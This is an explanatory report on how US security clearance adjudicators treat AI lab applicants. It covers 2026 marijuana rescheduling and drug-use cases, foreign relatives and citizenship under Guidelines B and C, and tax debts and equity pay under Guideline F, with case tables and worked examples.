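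On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) immediately removed from Schedule I both FDA-approved drugs that contain marijuana and marijuana products covered by a state medical license. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche could act before any hearing because he used a power to reschedule drugs to meet US treaty obligations. Recreational marijuana stayed in Schedule I, pending a hearing that was to begin on June 29.

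That hearing had not led to a ruling by early December, and any ruling by the judge will be only a recommendation. The Drug Enforcement Administration's chief administrative law judge, Derek Julius, halted the case on September 29 while he considered whether to admit a GAO report on how the government schedules drugs. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, notes that the report contained no finding about cannabis. Julius later refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on the report but allowed more written briefs (NORML, 2026, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*). The parties had filed their final briefs by November 6 (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

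The April rule is also being challenged in court. The D.C. Circuit declined in September to freeze it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling*. *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules* (Angell, 2026) reports that in late November a federal appeals court temporarily blocked restrictions the Drug Enforcement Administration wanted to place on medical marijuana companies seeking federal registration. That dispute is about companies and doesn't settle whether a patient can hold a clearance.

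Nothing has changed for most applicants. Recreational use is still illegal, and Guideline H and the Bond Amendment are the same as before. John Berry, a clearance lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs, said in April that the president could change this by ordering an amendment to SEAD 4 that excluded marijuana, but that nobody had proposed one. ODNI has not announced any change on cannabis in its revision of SEAD 4.

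Medical users are the only group with an arguable case. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026) that the April rule has no practical effect on people with clearances. Guideline H applies to every controlled substance in Schedules I to V, so a drug that moves from Schedule I to Schedule III is still covered. By contrast, HSToday's *Does Marijuana Reclassification Affect Me?*, written before the rule, said that a move to Schedule III would let clearance holders use marijuana with a valid prescription.

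Arnold & Porter's argument from the schedules is incomplete. Testosterone and ketamine are also in Schedule III, and taking them as a doctor prescribes is neither misuse under Guideline H nor unlawful use under the Bond Amendment. Eligibility should therefore depend on whether the patient's use is lawful under federal law. That looks most plausible for an FDA-approved drug taken on prescription. State programs generally rely on a doctor's recommendation, not a prescription, so a patient with a state card is in a weaker position. Arnold & Porter advise that medical use remains off limits even where a state permits it, and ODNI has issued nothing to the contrary, so an applicant who relied on the April rule would be taking a large risk.

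The rule may also affect investors. Haines based her warning on the federal ban on growing and selling marijuana. If a medical grower obtains federal registration, owning shares in it may no longer suggest disregard for the law, but adjudicators have no guidance to that effect.

### What has decided actual cases

Judges Hogan and Harvey both denied technology workers clearances in early 2026 for using marijuana while holding a clearance. The table compares their cases with an older denial from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals and a favorable decision summarized in the law firm Tully Legal's guide, *Understanding Guideline H Drug Involvement*.

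| Applicant | Use | Last use | Candor and other facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor employee with computer certifications (Hogan) | Bought and used marijuana while cleared | Early 2023 | Hid it at a polygraph, then corrected the record ten weeks later | Refused, 2026 |
| Automation engineer and programmer (Harvey) | Used marijuana while cleared and failed a drug test | Early 2023 | Gave varying accounts of when he started and for how long | Refused, 2026 |
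| Former aerospace worker (Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals) | Frequent, at times daily | July 2019, two months before he applied | Had resumed using after he left the industry in 2017 | Refused |
| Applicant in a law firm's summary (Tully Legal) | Stopped on learning that federal law prohibited it | More than three years earlier | Disclosed it on several applications | Drug concern mitigated |

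The clearest difference is that Hogan's applicant used marijuana while holding a clearance, whereas the successful applicant stopped once he learned the rule. Time alone doesn't explain the results, because both applicants had stopped about three years before their decisions. The concealment doesn't either, because Hogan found it mitigated.

Harvey's case fits the same explanation but is weaker evidence for it, because the engineer's changing account gave the judge another reason to doubt him. Recent and heavy use seems enough to explain the aerospace worker's result. Someone who was using marijuana in July and applies in September has had almost no time to show that he has stopped.

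Four cases are too few to show how often drug use leads to refusal, and a law firm has a reason to publicize a success. Contested cases are also the hard ones, because applicants never go before a judge if the adjudicator excuses their drug use. Still, the pattern broadly matches the drug cases in the ClearanceJobs tally.

Even a successful applicant may have a long wait. In *ADP No. 23-01280* (Wesley, 2024), the judge found the drug concerns mitigated and approved the applicant for a position of public trust almost 14 months after the statement of reasons. Such positions involve sensitive work but not necessarily classified information. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00197* (Benson, 2025), it took a little over 11 months to refuse an applicant under both Guideline H and Guideline J, which covers criminal conduct. Because illegal drug use is also a crime, the government can raise the same facts under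 more than one guideline, and the applicant has to answer each.

### Psychedelics and misused stimulants

The 2021 memorandum covers only cannabis, so someone who has used psychedelics can't rely on its assurance about past use. LSD, psilocybin and MDMA are in Schedule I. Oregon and Colorado license supervised psilocybin sessions, but that helps a clearance applicant no more than a state's cannabis law does. The Guideline H conditions still apply, so an applicant who tried mushrooms once, three years ago, can argue that the use was infrequent and is unlikely to recur.

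Drug use abroad can also raise concerns. Under Guideline E, ODNI lists conduct abroad that is legal locally but illegal in the United States among the things that could expose someone to pressure. An engineer who took ayahuasca at a retreat in Peru may therefore need to explain it, even if she broke no Peruvian law.

Stimulants such as Adderall are legal with a prescription, and someone who takes them as directed for attention deficit disorder has not misused them. A student who takes a classmate's pills to finish a thesis has, and so has someone who takes more than their doctor prescribed. The mitigating condition for prescription drugs won't help the student, because it applies only when a doctor prescribed the drugs for a severe or prolonged illness. The student would have to rely on the passage of time and a record of abstinence.

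### Does the rule screen for risk or shrink the pool?

Defenders of the rule point to several risks, and Government Executive (2022) lists three that adjudicators consider: someone under the influence may accidentally compromise classified information, illegal drug users may behave irresponsibly in other ways, and active users may be dependent on the drug. These concerns are reasonable, but they also apply to alcohol. Under Guideline G, the government objects to alcohol only when drinking has caused trouble or seems likely to, whereas under Guideline H any illegal cannabis use is a potential problem. Impairment can't justify the difference, so the case for treating cannabis more strictly depends mostly on its illegality.

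Someone who uses cannabis while holding a clearance has broken a rule they knew about and had agreed to follow. Even if cannabis itself does no harm, this is evidence of how they treat rules they disagree with. Classified work involves many rules that seem pointless to the people who have to follow them, such as leaving a phone outside the room, and the government wants staff who follow them anyway.

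The argument is much weaker for past use. A 24-year-old who bought cannabis from a licensed shop in Oakland, before anyone had mentioned a clearance, was doing what millions of other people do. The purchase reveals little about whether that person would leak a secret. No published figures seem to compare the security records of former users and people who never used, so neither side can show how much risk the rule removes.

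The number of recruits lost is also hard to measure. Refusal rates leave out everyone who never applies, including people who would rather keep using cannabis and people who wrongly believe that having tried it rules them out. Employers could easily correct that belief by explaining the 2021 memorandum. The loss of talent from people who would rather keep using cannabis is probably greatest among young engineers in states where it is legal, the people AI labs tend to hire.

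Some members of Congress want to go further. In September 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, and Zachary Nunn, a Republican, introduced the CURE Act, which would stop the government from refusing federal jobs or clearances because of past marijuana use and offer relief to people who have already lost opportunities (Angell, 2026, *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances*). An engineer who stopped years before applying is already likely to be approved, so the act would mostly remove any remaining doubt over cannabis. It could make a bigger difference to someone like the applicant before Hogan. Whether Congress should protect him is a harder question, because his case also involves breaking a known rule.

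## How are foreign citizenship, relatives and contacts judged?

Foreign birth alone doesn't count against a US citizen, but having close relatives in certain countries can lead to a clearance being refused, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong.

### The citizenship rule and its exception

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, restricts eligibility to US citizens. Naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the United States, but green card holders don't qualify, however long they have lived in the country. This matters to AI labs because about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

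The order allows one exception for foreign nationals, known as a limited access authorization. It lets one person see particular classified information for a specific contract or project, but it is not a clearance. The person must have special expertise, and the agency must have a compelling reason connected with its mission. The government must also be able to investigate the person's previous ten years, which is hard if they spent most of that time in a country that won't cooperate.

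A person with this authorization can't see Top Secret information, or anything the United States would not release to their own country. A British researcher could therefore see some Secret material, but a Chinese national could see practically nothing, because the United States doesn't share classified information with China.

The federal rule for cleared companies, 32 CFR 117.10, also excludes intelligence, Restricted Data and communications security information, which includes material on how the government protects its codes and keys. These exclusions probably cover most of what an intelligence agency would want a foreign cryptographer's help with. The rule allows the authorization only in rare circumstances, when a specific contract urgently needs an unusual skill, so a lab could not plan to staff a project this way.

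### What Guideline B covers

Most of the difficult cases involve people who are already citizens. Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, ODNI gives two reasons for concern about foreign contacts and interests. They may divide a person's allegiance, or they may give someone a way to manipulate or pressure the person. Nine conditions can count against an applicant:

- contact of any kind with a foreign relative, friend, colleague or other person, if it creates a heightened risk of exploitation, inducement, manipulation, pressure or coercion
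- connections to a foreign person, group, government or country that the applicant might want to help by passing on protected information or technology
- failure to report a foreign association when required
- counterintelligence information suggesting that the person's access may be an unacceptable risk
- a shared home with anyone, whatever their citizenship, if the relationship creates a heightened risk
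- substantial business, financial or property interests in a foreign country or foreign-owned business that could expose the person to a heightened risk or a conflict of interest
- unauthorized association with a known or suspected agent or employee of a foreign intelligence service
- signs that people from a foreign country are trying to make the applicant more vulnerable
- conduct, especially abroad, that leaves the applicant open to foreign pressure

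Six conditions can mitigate the concern:

- The relationships, the country and the relatives' positions there make it unlikely that the applicant will have to choose between a foreign interest and the United States.
- There is no conflict of interest, because the foreign loyalty is minimal or because the applicant has such "deep and longstanding" ties in the United States that they would resolve any conflict in its favor.
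- The contact is so casual and infrequent that it creates little risk.
- The contact is on US government business, or the agency head has approved it.
- The applicant has promptly followed agency rules on reporting foreign contacts.
- The foreign property or business interest is too small or routine to cause a conflict or serve as leverage.

The second condition is usually the most important for an immigrant who is settled in the United States. Judges can be flexible about applying the fourth and fifth to someone who has never worked for an agency. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, for example, Hale (2026) applied the fifth to a professor who had followed his university's reporting rules.

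### How judges apply the "heightened risk" test

Even one relative abroad can meet the first disqualifying condition, but only if the relationship creates a heightened risk. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, defines this as a risk greater than the normal risk of having a family member who lives under a foreign government. The level of risk depends mostly on the country. Judges consider whether its government is authoritarian, spies on the United States or abuses human rights, and whether the relatives work for that government or depend on it. They also consider terrorism in the country.

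Ties to allied countries get some scrutiny too. Hale noted that friendly countries have spied on the United States, especially in economic, scientific and technical fields. But he found no heightened risk from Spain, and the government's lawyer had offered no evidence about that country.

Applicants usually admit that they have relatives abroad, so most of these cases depend on whether they can mitigate the security concern. If the country is hostile to the United States, DOHA's Appeal Board requires the applicant to meet a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. The board treats a country as hostile if its policies consistently threaten US national security, even if no fighting has broken out or is imminent. China and Russia both meet this definition. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, Foreman (2026) applied the same burden to an applicant with ties to Iraq, reasoning that although the country itself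 may not be hostile, powerful groups there target Americans.

Judges also presume that people care about their immediate family and their spouse's immediate family, and that contact with immediate family is not casual. Harvey cites an Appeal Board ruling that contact every two or three months is frequent. Applicants often say they talk to their parents only about health and grandchildren. This helps a little at most, because the judge is worried about the applicant's affection for their parents.

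An American with no foreign background can therefore have a Guideline B problem through marriage. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the applicant spoke no Chinese and could barely communicate with his wife's parents. His wife had become a US citizen in 2022 and had not visited China for more than a decade. The Appeal Board still reversed the decision to grant him a clearance, because she remained close to her parents and to two cousins who had grown up with her like sisters.

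### What separated grants from refusals

The engineer whose case Harvey decided probably most resembles a typical lab researcher. He came from China as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at a US university, and became a citizen in 2022. His managers called his work exceptional. His mother had been a hospital desk clerk, and his father had been a clerk at a government agency before retiring after a stroke. Harvey refused the engineer a clearance because he called his parents once or twice a week and they could not be shielded from the Chinese government.

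Two other 2026 rulings by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' Appeal Board concern relatives in countries that are partners of the United States. The board reversed the grant of a clearance to a man with parents in Taiwan in *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), and sent a software engineer's case back to the judge because of his sister in Israel in *ISCR Case No. 24-02063* (2026). In two cases involving India, Harvey (2017) found the concern mitigated in *ISCR Case No. 16-02199*, but Price (2025) denied a chief technology officer a clearance in *ISCR Case No. 24-02059*.

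| Applicant | Ties abroad | Ties in the United States | Result | Judge or office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineer born in China | Parents in China | Wife and three daughters, all citizens; home; retirement savings | Refused | Harvey |
| Husband of a woman born in China | Her parents, two aunts and two cousins in China | Wife and child; about $400,000 in assets | Grant reversed | Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals |
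| Contractor employee in his mid-20s, born in the US and raised in Taiwan | Parents in Taiwan; four months' compulsory military service there | Sister in New York; about $660 in a savings plan | Grant reversed | Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals |
| Software engineer born in the US | Sister and her husband in Israel, both former soldiers | Wife and brother; two US degrees | Grant sent back to the judge | Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals |
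| Chief technology officer born in India | Mother, stepfather and in-laws in India; apartment there | Wife and children; home since 2006 | Refused, also over debts | Price |
| Applicant with ties to India | Smaller financial ties; father a retired Indian tax official | Wife and two children, all citizens | Concern mitigated | Harvey |
| Engineering professor born in Spain | Parents in Spain; Spanish advisory boards; Chinese business partners | Family; home; a high government award for research | Granted | Hale |

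The foreign country involved explains a lot of this. The Chinese-born engineer and the 2017 applicant each had a wife and children who were US citizens living in the United States, but only the engineer had to overcome the "very heavy burden". Harvey called the engineer's ties to the United States strong but still found them insufficient. However, the two decisions are nine years apart, and judges have to assess each country as it is at the time.

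A lack of evidence about the executive's life in the United States hurt him in the second India case. Price accepted that India's government and the relatives' positions made it unlikely that he would have to choose between them and the United States. That satisfied one mitigating condition, but he also needed to show that his American ties would prevail in a conflict. He said he had about $500,000 in net US assets but submitted no documents to prove it. He had also chosen to have his case decided on the written file, and he didn't respond when the government sent him its evidence. Someone in his position would do much better to attend a hearing with bank statements, a mortgage record and a few witnesses.

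Where relatives live can matter more than their citizenship. The Chinese-born engineer's parents-in-law were still Chinese citizens, but they had moved to the United States as permanent residents in 2024 and 2025, and Harvey found the concern about them mitigated. A relative's plan to move does not count. In the Israel case, the judge relied on the sister's statement that she and her husband hoped to settle in America in the next few years, and the Appeal Board held that this was an error.

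Being honest and having ordinary relatives help much less than applicants expect. The parents in Taiwan were a retired electronics worker and a housewife with no government connections, but the board said that relatives' obscurity is not a useful measure of risk, because the concern comes from the relationship itself. In both reversals, it said the applicant's character was not at issue, because even a person of the best character might be tempted to protect a parent.

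Calling home less often once the process has begun doesn't help either. The wife in the China case cut her video calls with her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared her husband would lose his job. The board gave this little weight, since the relationship hadn't changed. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (Harvey, 2026), a Russian-born engineer had also reduced contact with his family to ease the government's concerns. Harvey refused him a clearance, and the Appeal Board upheld the refusal that June.

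The Spanish-born professor made changes even later and got full credit for them. He resigned from two Spanish advisory boards on April 1, 2026, 13 days after his hearing. He had also founded US companies with two former doctoral students from China. One student left the first company in 2025, and the other cut the professor's share of the second from 30 to 5 percent. Hale treated these ties as severed or heavily diluted, although the professor had eaten lunch with one of the students as recently as December. Phoning a son less often doesn't end a family tie the way resigning ends an advisory role, but Hale was still more generous to the professor than the board was to people with relatives in China.

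A favorable decision can still be overturned on appeal. Judge Richard Cefola approved both the Taiwan and the Israel applicants, but used only three or four sentences to explain why each family tie was harmless. In the Israel case, the appeal board told him to describe the foreign government's intelligence activities and the terrorism risk, name each mitigating condition that applied, and explain how the facts met every part of it. He issued the new decision, *ISCR Case No. 24-02063* (Cefola, 2026), on May 26, 14 months after the statement of reasons. An applicant's lawyer can reduce the risk of a reversal by giving the judge evidence on each of those points at the first hearing.

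Judges still approve some contested cases. Hogan (2026) found the foreign influence concerns mitigated in *ISCR Case No. 23-02606* in March, and Price (2026) did the same in *ISCR Case No. 22-02039* in July. The applicant in the July case had applied in April 2022, more than four years earlier.

### Foreign property and accounts

Guideline B covers "substantial" foreign interests but gives no dollar threshold, so judges tend to compare what a person owns abroad with what they own in the United States. In the 2017 India case, the applicant's American assets and other financial ties, excluding his job, were about five times his Indian ones. This is the clearest ratio in these decisions, but it isn't a rule, and family ties also counted.

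The Indian-born executive had bought his apartment in 2016 for about $40,000 with his US savings, and its value had roughly doubled by 2024. He called it insignificant to his finances, which may well have been true, but he had not documented the American assets that would have shown it. In the Russian case, the applicant's wife owned a share of a condominium worth about $52,000, which her father rented out. The couple offered to transfer her share to her father. That would have removed one allegation, but the concern about the relatives would have remained.

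A small foreign bank balance rarely matters. The man with parents in Taiwan had about $300 in a bank there, but the Appeal Board objected that he had too few assets anywhere to show deep roots in the United States. This puts people in their twenties at a disadvantage, because they have had little time to buy a house or build up savings. But the applicant before Foreman had sold his American home, moved to Baghdad and made an Iraqi bank his main one, and Foreman counted the account against him.

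### Guideline C: foreign preference

Guideline C concerns what applicants do, such as choosing to serve another country's interests. Dual citizenship is not disqualifying in itself. ODNI requires an objective showing that the foreign citizenship conflicts with US national interests, or that the person tried to conceal it. The same standard applies to acquiring a second citizenship and to using the rights of a foreign citizen, such as voting or holding a passport.

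The conditions that may disqualify someone are:

- applying for or acquiring another citizenship
- failing to disclose a foreign passport or identity card when required
- failing to use a US passport to enter or leave the United States
- taking or seeking a job, position or political office in a foreign government or military, or otherwise serving foreign interests in conflict with US national security
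- using foreign citizenship to protect money or business abroad in violation of US law
- trying to give up US citizenship

The first item probably means that an adjudicator should look for a conflict or concealment and drop the matter if neither exists. That reading reconciles it with the statement that a second citizenship is harmless. Mitigating conditions include citizenship that came only from birth or parentage, rights exercised before the person became a US citizen, willingness to renounce the foreign citizenship, and ties to a country that poses little risk. Service that US law authorized can also be excused.

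Guideline C seems to be easier for applicants to satisfy than Guideline B. The professor kept his Spanish passport and still won his case, although Hale found that his work for Spanish government boards raised a Guideline C concern. The Russian-born engineer had renewed his Russian passport in 2024 in case his mother fell ill, but the government charged him only under Guideline B. Foreman held that living in Iraq did not by itself meet any of Guideline C's disqualifying conditions, but denied the man a clearance under Guideline B.

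Guideline A, on allegiance, is for much more serious conduct. It covers involvement in or support for espionage, sabotage, treason, terrorism or sedition. It also covers sympathy with groups that use force or illegal means against American governments or to stop people from exercising their rights. Concerns about brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest can be mitigated. Having foreign relatives doesn't raise a concern under this guideline.

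### A worked example

Suppose a lab sponsors a machine-learning researcher for a Secret clearance. She came from China in 2012 for her doctorate, married an American and became a citizen in 2023. Her parents are retired and live in Chengdu. She has about $4,000 in a Chinese bank account that she opened as a student. She has also written papers with researchers in Beijing and Singapore.

**Her former citizenship** should cause little trouble. She can provide her naturalization certificate, her US passport and any evidence that she no longer uses a Chinese passport. The Chinese-born engineer's case includes testimony that China automatically ends the citizenship of people who naturalize elsewhere.

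She should list the bank account, then close it if she can and move the money to the United States. Useful evidence would be the final statement, a record of the transfer, and proof that she reported the account to the tax authorities, if required. Statements for her American savings and home would show how small the account was by comparison. If she can't close it without traveling to China, a recent statement showing a small, inactive balance should be nearly as good.

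A co-author abroad counts as a foreign contact, and an AI researcher could have dozens. She should list the papers, who employed and funded each co-author, what they worked on, and when she last heard from them. Contact that stopped when a paper came out is fairly easy to describe as casual and infrequent. A continuing project with a Chinese state laboratory would be much harder to excuse, because it would involve both a hostile country and technology that its government wants. Hale's decision suggests that ending the project would help, especially if she can show when it ended. Ordinary conferences are less of a worry. The professor had been to China two or three times for them, and Hale didn't hold it against him.

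She would probably lose because of her parents. She can describe her marriage, home and career, and bring colleagues to vouch for her, but the engineer whose case Harvey heard did all of that. If her parents draw state pensions, the government can argue that China could stop the payments to put pressure on her, as Harvey suggested in the engineer's case. It would probably help most if her parents moved permanently to the United States. As a citizen she can sponsor them for green cards, but an application in progress wouldn't count, and they may not want to leave. She shouldn't phone them less to seem distant.

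The same researcher would have a good chance of approval if her parents lived in Madrid. If they lived in China, her lab should expect a long, contested case and have someone else ready to do the work. Conditional eligibility is unlikely to help her, because DCSA doesn't offer it for foreign influence.

### Does the test penalize origin?

The Indian-born executive made the main criticism, arguing that his family would be equally dear to him wherever they lived, so the government should judge his loyalty and character and ignore his relatives' citizenship. He made the same point about his apartment abroad, since someone could threaten his American house too.

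ODNI's formal answer is that the government does not discriminate by national origin. The cases partly support this, since the applicant in the Israel case, his parents and the man raised in Taiwan were all born in the United States. A Chinese-born researcher whose whole family had moved to Seattle might have little to explain. The executive's argument also does not account for a foreign government's far greater power over people and property on its own territory.

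But the burden falls mainly on recent immigrants and their spouses, who can do little about it. A former cannabis user can build up a record of abstinence, but an applicant whose parents live in China can't change that through another ten years of exemplary work. The fiscal 2021 refusal figures that Jones describes pool all applicants together, so they can't show whether people with family in China fare worse than people with family in Britain, and the cases above are too few to tell.

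The first counterintelligence argument for the test is that a foreign government could use relatives as leverage. The Appeal Board notes that people have betrayed secrets for many reasons, including threats against someone they love. Harvey adds that China enforces its laws arbitrarily and bars some US citizens from leaving. Such a government could plausibly threaten an engineer's elderly father, and the engineer might never report it. Harvey also records an assessment that China almost certainly has a strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, so lab staff are likely targets.

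He also wrote in his decision that about 80 percent of the Justice Department's economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of trade secret theft cases have some link to China. These figures are good evidence that China wants American technology, but much weaker evidence for the family test, because they don't show how many of the accused acted because their relatives were under pressure. Some may have acted for money. The figures also depend on which cases investigators chose to pursue.

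Just Security argues that labs should judge employees who are not US citizens by their contacts and conduct, with more scrutiny for those who could move model weights or disable safeguards. The proposal was prompted partly by the June 2026 export-control letter that led Anthropic to cut off its foreign staff from two models. It is based on an existing arms-export rule that screens for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their nationals, and business or financial ties. This is fairer than excluding people by passport, but it might not help the researcher in the example, since weekly calls to Chengdu are continuing contact.

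A more practical complaint is that nobody has explained what would satisfy the "very heavy burden". The Chinese-born engineer had an American family, a home, strong references and no property or bank account in China, and Harvey didn't say what further evidence would have been enough. The Appeal Board could fix part of this by describing a case that would succeed. DCSA could also extend conditional eligibility to Guideline B, for example by clearing someone for one project on condition that they report every approach and stay out of the country concerned. The government would still have to decide whether any condition on the employee can protect against a threat to a parent in China.

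## When do money, side work or computer misuse count against an applicant?

Applicants can usually do something about an unpaid tax bill, unlike where their parents live, and judges care a great deal about when they do it. Several of the applicants below lost their cases largely because they filed or paid their taxes only after the government had asked about the problem.

### What Guideline F covers

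Under Guideline F of *SEAD 4* (2017), debt is a concern because someone short of money may do something illegal to get it, and because not paying bills may show poor self-control, poor judgment or unwillingness to follow rules. Wealth is a concern only if the person can't explain it, since the money might come from crime, including espionage. These facts may disqualify an applicant:

- inability to pay debts
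- unwillingness to pay them, whatever the person can afford
- a history of not meeting financial obligations
- deceptive or illegal practices, such as embezzlement, expense fraud or false loan statements
- consistent overspending or frivolous spending
- failure to file tax returns or pay income tax, or filing fraudulently
- unexplained affluence, meaning a lifestyle, a rise in net worth or money transfers that don't fit the person's known legal income
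- borrowing to gamble or to pay gambling debts
- concealing gambling losses or other problems that gambling has caused

Seven conditions can mitigate the concern:

- The problem is old, rare or unlikely to recur.
- It arose largely from events beyond the person's control, such as a layoff, an illness or a divorce, and the person acted responsibly.
- The person has had financial counseling from a legitimate source, and the problem is clearly coming under control.
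- The person began a good-faith effort to repay and is keeping to it.
- The person has a reasonable, documented basis for disputing the debt.
- The affluence came from a legal source.
- The person has arranged with the tax authority to file or pay, and is complying.

### Unpaid and unfiled taxes

The SF-86 asks whether, in the past seven years, an applicant has failed to file a tax return or pay a tax when required, according to *Unfiled Taxes and Your Clearance*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.Net blog. A late return can count even if the government owed the applicant money.

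In *ISCR Case No. 15-05820*, Hess (2019) refused a clearance to a senior software engineer who had filed his tax returns late six years in a row. In 2011 his employer issued stock options that counted as income, then sent him an incorrect tax form. Correcting it took several years, and he didn't file while he waited. He also wrongly believed that people due a refund had up to three years to file. He was usually due a refund, and his shortfall for 2014 was only about $90.

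Because $90 is too little to tempt anyone to sell secrets, the case was about whether the applicant followed rules. Hess accepted that the employer's mistake was beyond the applicant's control. But the applicant kept filing late after an investigator questioned him about it in 2015, and he missed another deadline around the time he received his statement of reasons. An engineer with a disputed tax form would do better to file on time with the best figures available and amend the return later.

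Filing tax returns late for a single year can be enough to start a contested case. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals took up the case of a 33-year-old software engineer over only his 2020 federal and state returns, though he said he had paid the tax.

A payment plan helps but doesn't guarantee approval. Borgstrom (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00273*, denied clearance to a program manager who owed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about $1.34 million. The manager had been earning over $500,000 a year and said he had spent the money on golf club memberships and expensive sporting events. In July 2025 he agreed to pay $7,344 a month, and Borgstrom found that the mitigating condition on tax arrangements applied. But the manager had ignored his unfiled returns until his clearance came up for review. His first six payments covered about 3 percent of the debt, and at that rate he would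 need 15 years to clear it, even if no more interest accrued.

Applicants with smaller debts have also been refused. Matchinski (2017), in *ISCR Case No. 15-08908*, refused an applicant who had been repaying $51,669 for about a year, because he had not made enough progress. Mendez (2016), in *ISCR Case No. 15-00870*, found against a well-paid contractor who owed over $230,000 and had no repayment plan.

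Two judges reached opposite decisions about a married couple who had filed joint tax returns. Dorsey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00626*, approved the wife's clearance on April 2. Less than eight weeks later, Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00742*, refused one to her husband, a cybersecurity manager. The IRS had audited the couple's returns for 2015 to 2017 and disallowed his business expenses, and they had also underpaid for 2019 to 2021. One adviser died, and a firm they paid $18,000 told them to wait. In 2025 they borrowed against their home and paid the IRS $75,000, but the agency had not yet decided whether to accept their amended returns.

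Both judges gave the couple credit for their competent new accountant but noted that the payments came after the government had raised the issue. Dorsey put some of the blame on the earlier advisers and said the wife had relied too much on her husband. Harvey held the husband responsible for not checking his returns and for having too little tax withheld three years in a row. The husband ran the business and handled the taxes, which is a fair reason to treat the two differently. But he had also done most of the work of sorting out the debt, and Harvey had access to the decision in the wife's case. The choice of judge probably mattered, so the two cases are some evidence that decisions are inconsistent.

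### Defaulted debts and bankruptcy

DOHA's Appeal Board asks applicants with debts for a reasonable plan to resolve them and evidence that they are serious about carrying it out. Applicants don't have to be free of debt or pay every creditor at once.

In the automation engineer's case, Harvey listed the kinds of evidence that count, including bank statements, copies of checks, letters from creditors and written offers to settle. The engineer proved he had paid six of his 11 debts but had too little evidence about four others worth about $41,900. Harvey still found the concern mitigated, because the engineer had a good record before he lost his job in 2023 and now earned $118,000 a year.

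That was fairly generous. Harvey himself quoted an Appeal Board ruling that someone who takes out a consolidation loan has only converted old debt into new debt. The engineer had also borrowed about $24,000 more from his employer than he could show he had paid to creditors. *Debt Consolidation, Payment Plans, and Bankruptcy*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide, cites a June 2025 decision in which a judge held that a meaningful track record must include paying down debt.

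The cause of the debt also matters. In *ISCR Case No. 24-01243*, Curry (2026) approved an applicant in July 2026 because of the cause of the problem, the steps taken to resolve it and the applicant's present stability. The decision came almost 19 months after the statement of reasons.

Guideline F doesn't mention bankruptcy. An applicant who went bankrupt after a medical emergency can rely on the mitigating condition for events beyond their control, if they acted responsibly, but one who overspent for years still has to explain the overspending. Bankruptcy may also leave an applicant without a record of repaying debts, because a court can cancel unpaid ones. By that logic, Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which the debtor repays creditors over several years, should look better than Chapter 7, which usually wipes out unsecured debts within months.

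### How this applies to technology pay

Guideline F has no specific rule on share grants, stock options, tender offers or cryptocurrency, so adjudicators have to apply the general conditions.

The most likely problem is a tax bill on shares the employee can't sell yet. When a share grant vests, the employee owns the shares, and their value normally counts as that year's income. A private company may bar staff from selling, and it may withhold less tax than they owe. An engineer can therefore be worth several million dollars on paper but lack the cash to pay the tax.

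| Situation | Is it a problem? | Useful documents |
|---|---|---|
| Large share grant | No, if the engineer has paid the tax | Grant agreement, vesting record, wage statement |
| Tax on shares the engineer can't sell | Yes, if it remains unpaid after the deadline | Return filed on time, payment plan, proof of each payment |
| Loan secured on shares | Not while payments are up to date | Loan agreement, statements, evidence of other means to repay |
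| Sudden wealth from a tender offer | No, if the records match the money | Sale confirmation, bank record, tax return |
| Cryptocurrency | Only if gains are undeclared, the source of the money is unclear or there is a foreign link | Purchase and sale history, exchange statements, tax return |

A loan secured on shares can put an engineer's clearance at risk. If the share price collapses, the lender may demand repayment when the engineer can't raise the money, and the Appeal Board has held that a single unpaid debt can be enough to raise a concern. Although the engineer can't control the share price, borrowing heavily against one company's stock was the engineer's decision.

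In a tender offer, a company or its investors buy shares from staff, so an engineer might receive $3 million in a day. The engineer's net worth rises suddenly, but the money has a known legal source. The tax on the gain needs more care. In a 2015 case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, one of the alleged debts arose from the applicant's error in reporting his stock-trading gains.

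Someone who already holds a clearance may also have to report the payout. Under DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, people with Top Secret or Q clearances must report "financial anomalies", but those with Secret or L clearances don't have to. A multimillion-dollar payment would probably count, and telling the security officer does no harm.

Cleared contractor staff must report cryptocurrency that a foreign state backs, hosts or manages, and wallets hosted by foreign exchanges, according to a 2021 rule reproduced by FISWG, a working group of industrial security staff in Florida. ClearanceJobs' *Cryptocurrency reporting requirements clarified for security clearance holders* (2021) adds that clearance holders need not report a currency if they don't know it is foreign-backed, and says this still leaves some cases unclear. Bitcoin that an engineer keeps on a personal device seems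 to fall outside the rule.

It is less clear to applicants whether cryptocurrency counts as a "foreign financial interest" on the SF-86. *Can your cryptocurrency get a clearance*, an article by the law firm Steptoe from before the 2021 rule, answered only "possibly". Listing a wallet held on a foreign exchange is the safer choice.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer's shares vested in 2024 and she couldn't sell any. She filed her return on time in April 2025 but couldn't pay $180,000 of the tax she owed. She agreed with the IRS to pay $5,000 a month from that July, hired an accountant and had more tax withheld from her salary, so she paid her 2025 tax in full. Her lab sponsors her in September 2026. By then she has made 15 payments, totaling $75,000, and still owes $105,000 plus interest and penalties. She lists all of this on the SF-86.

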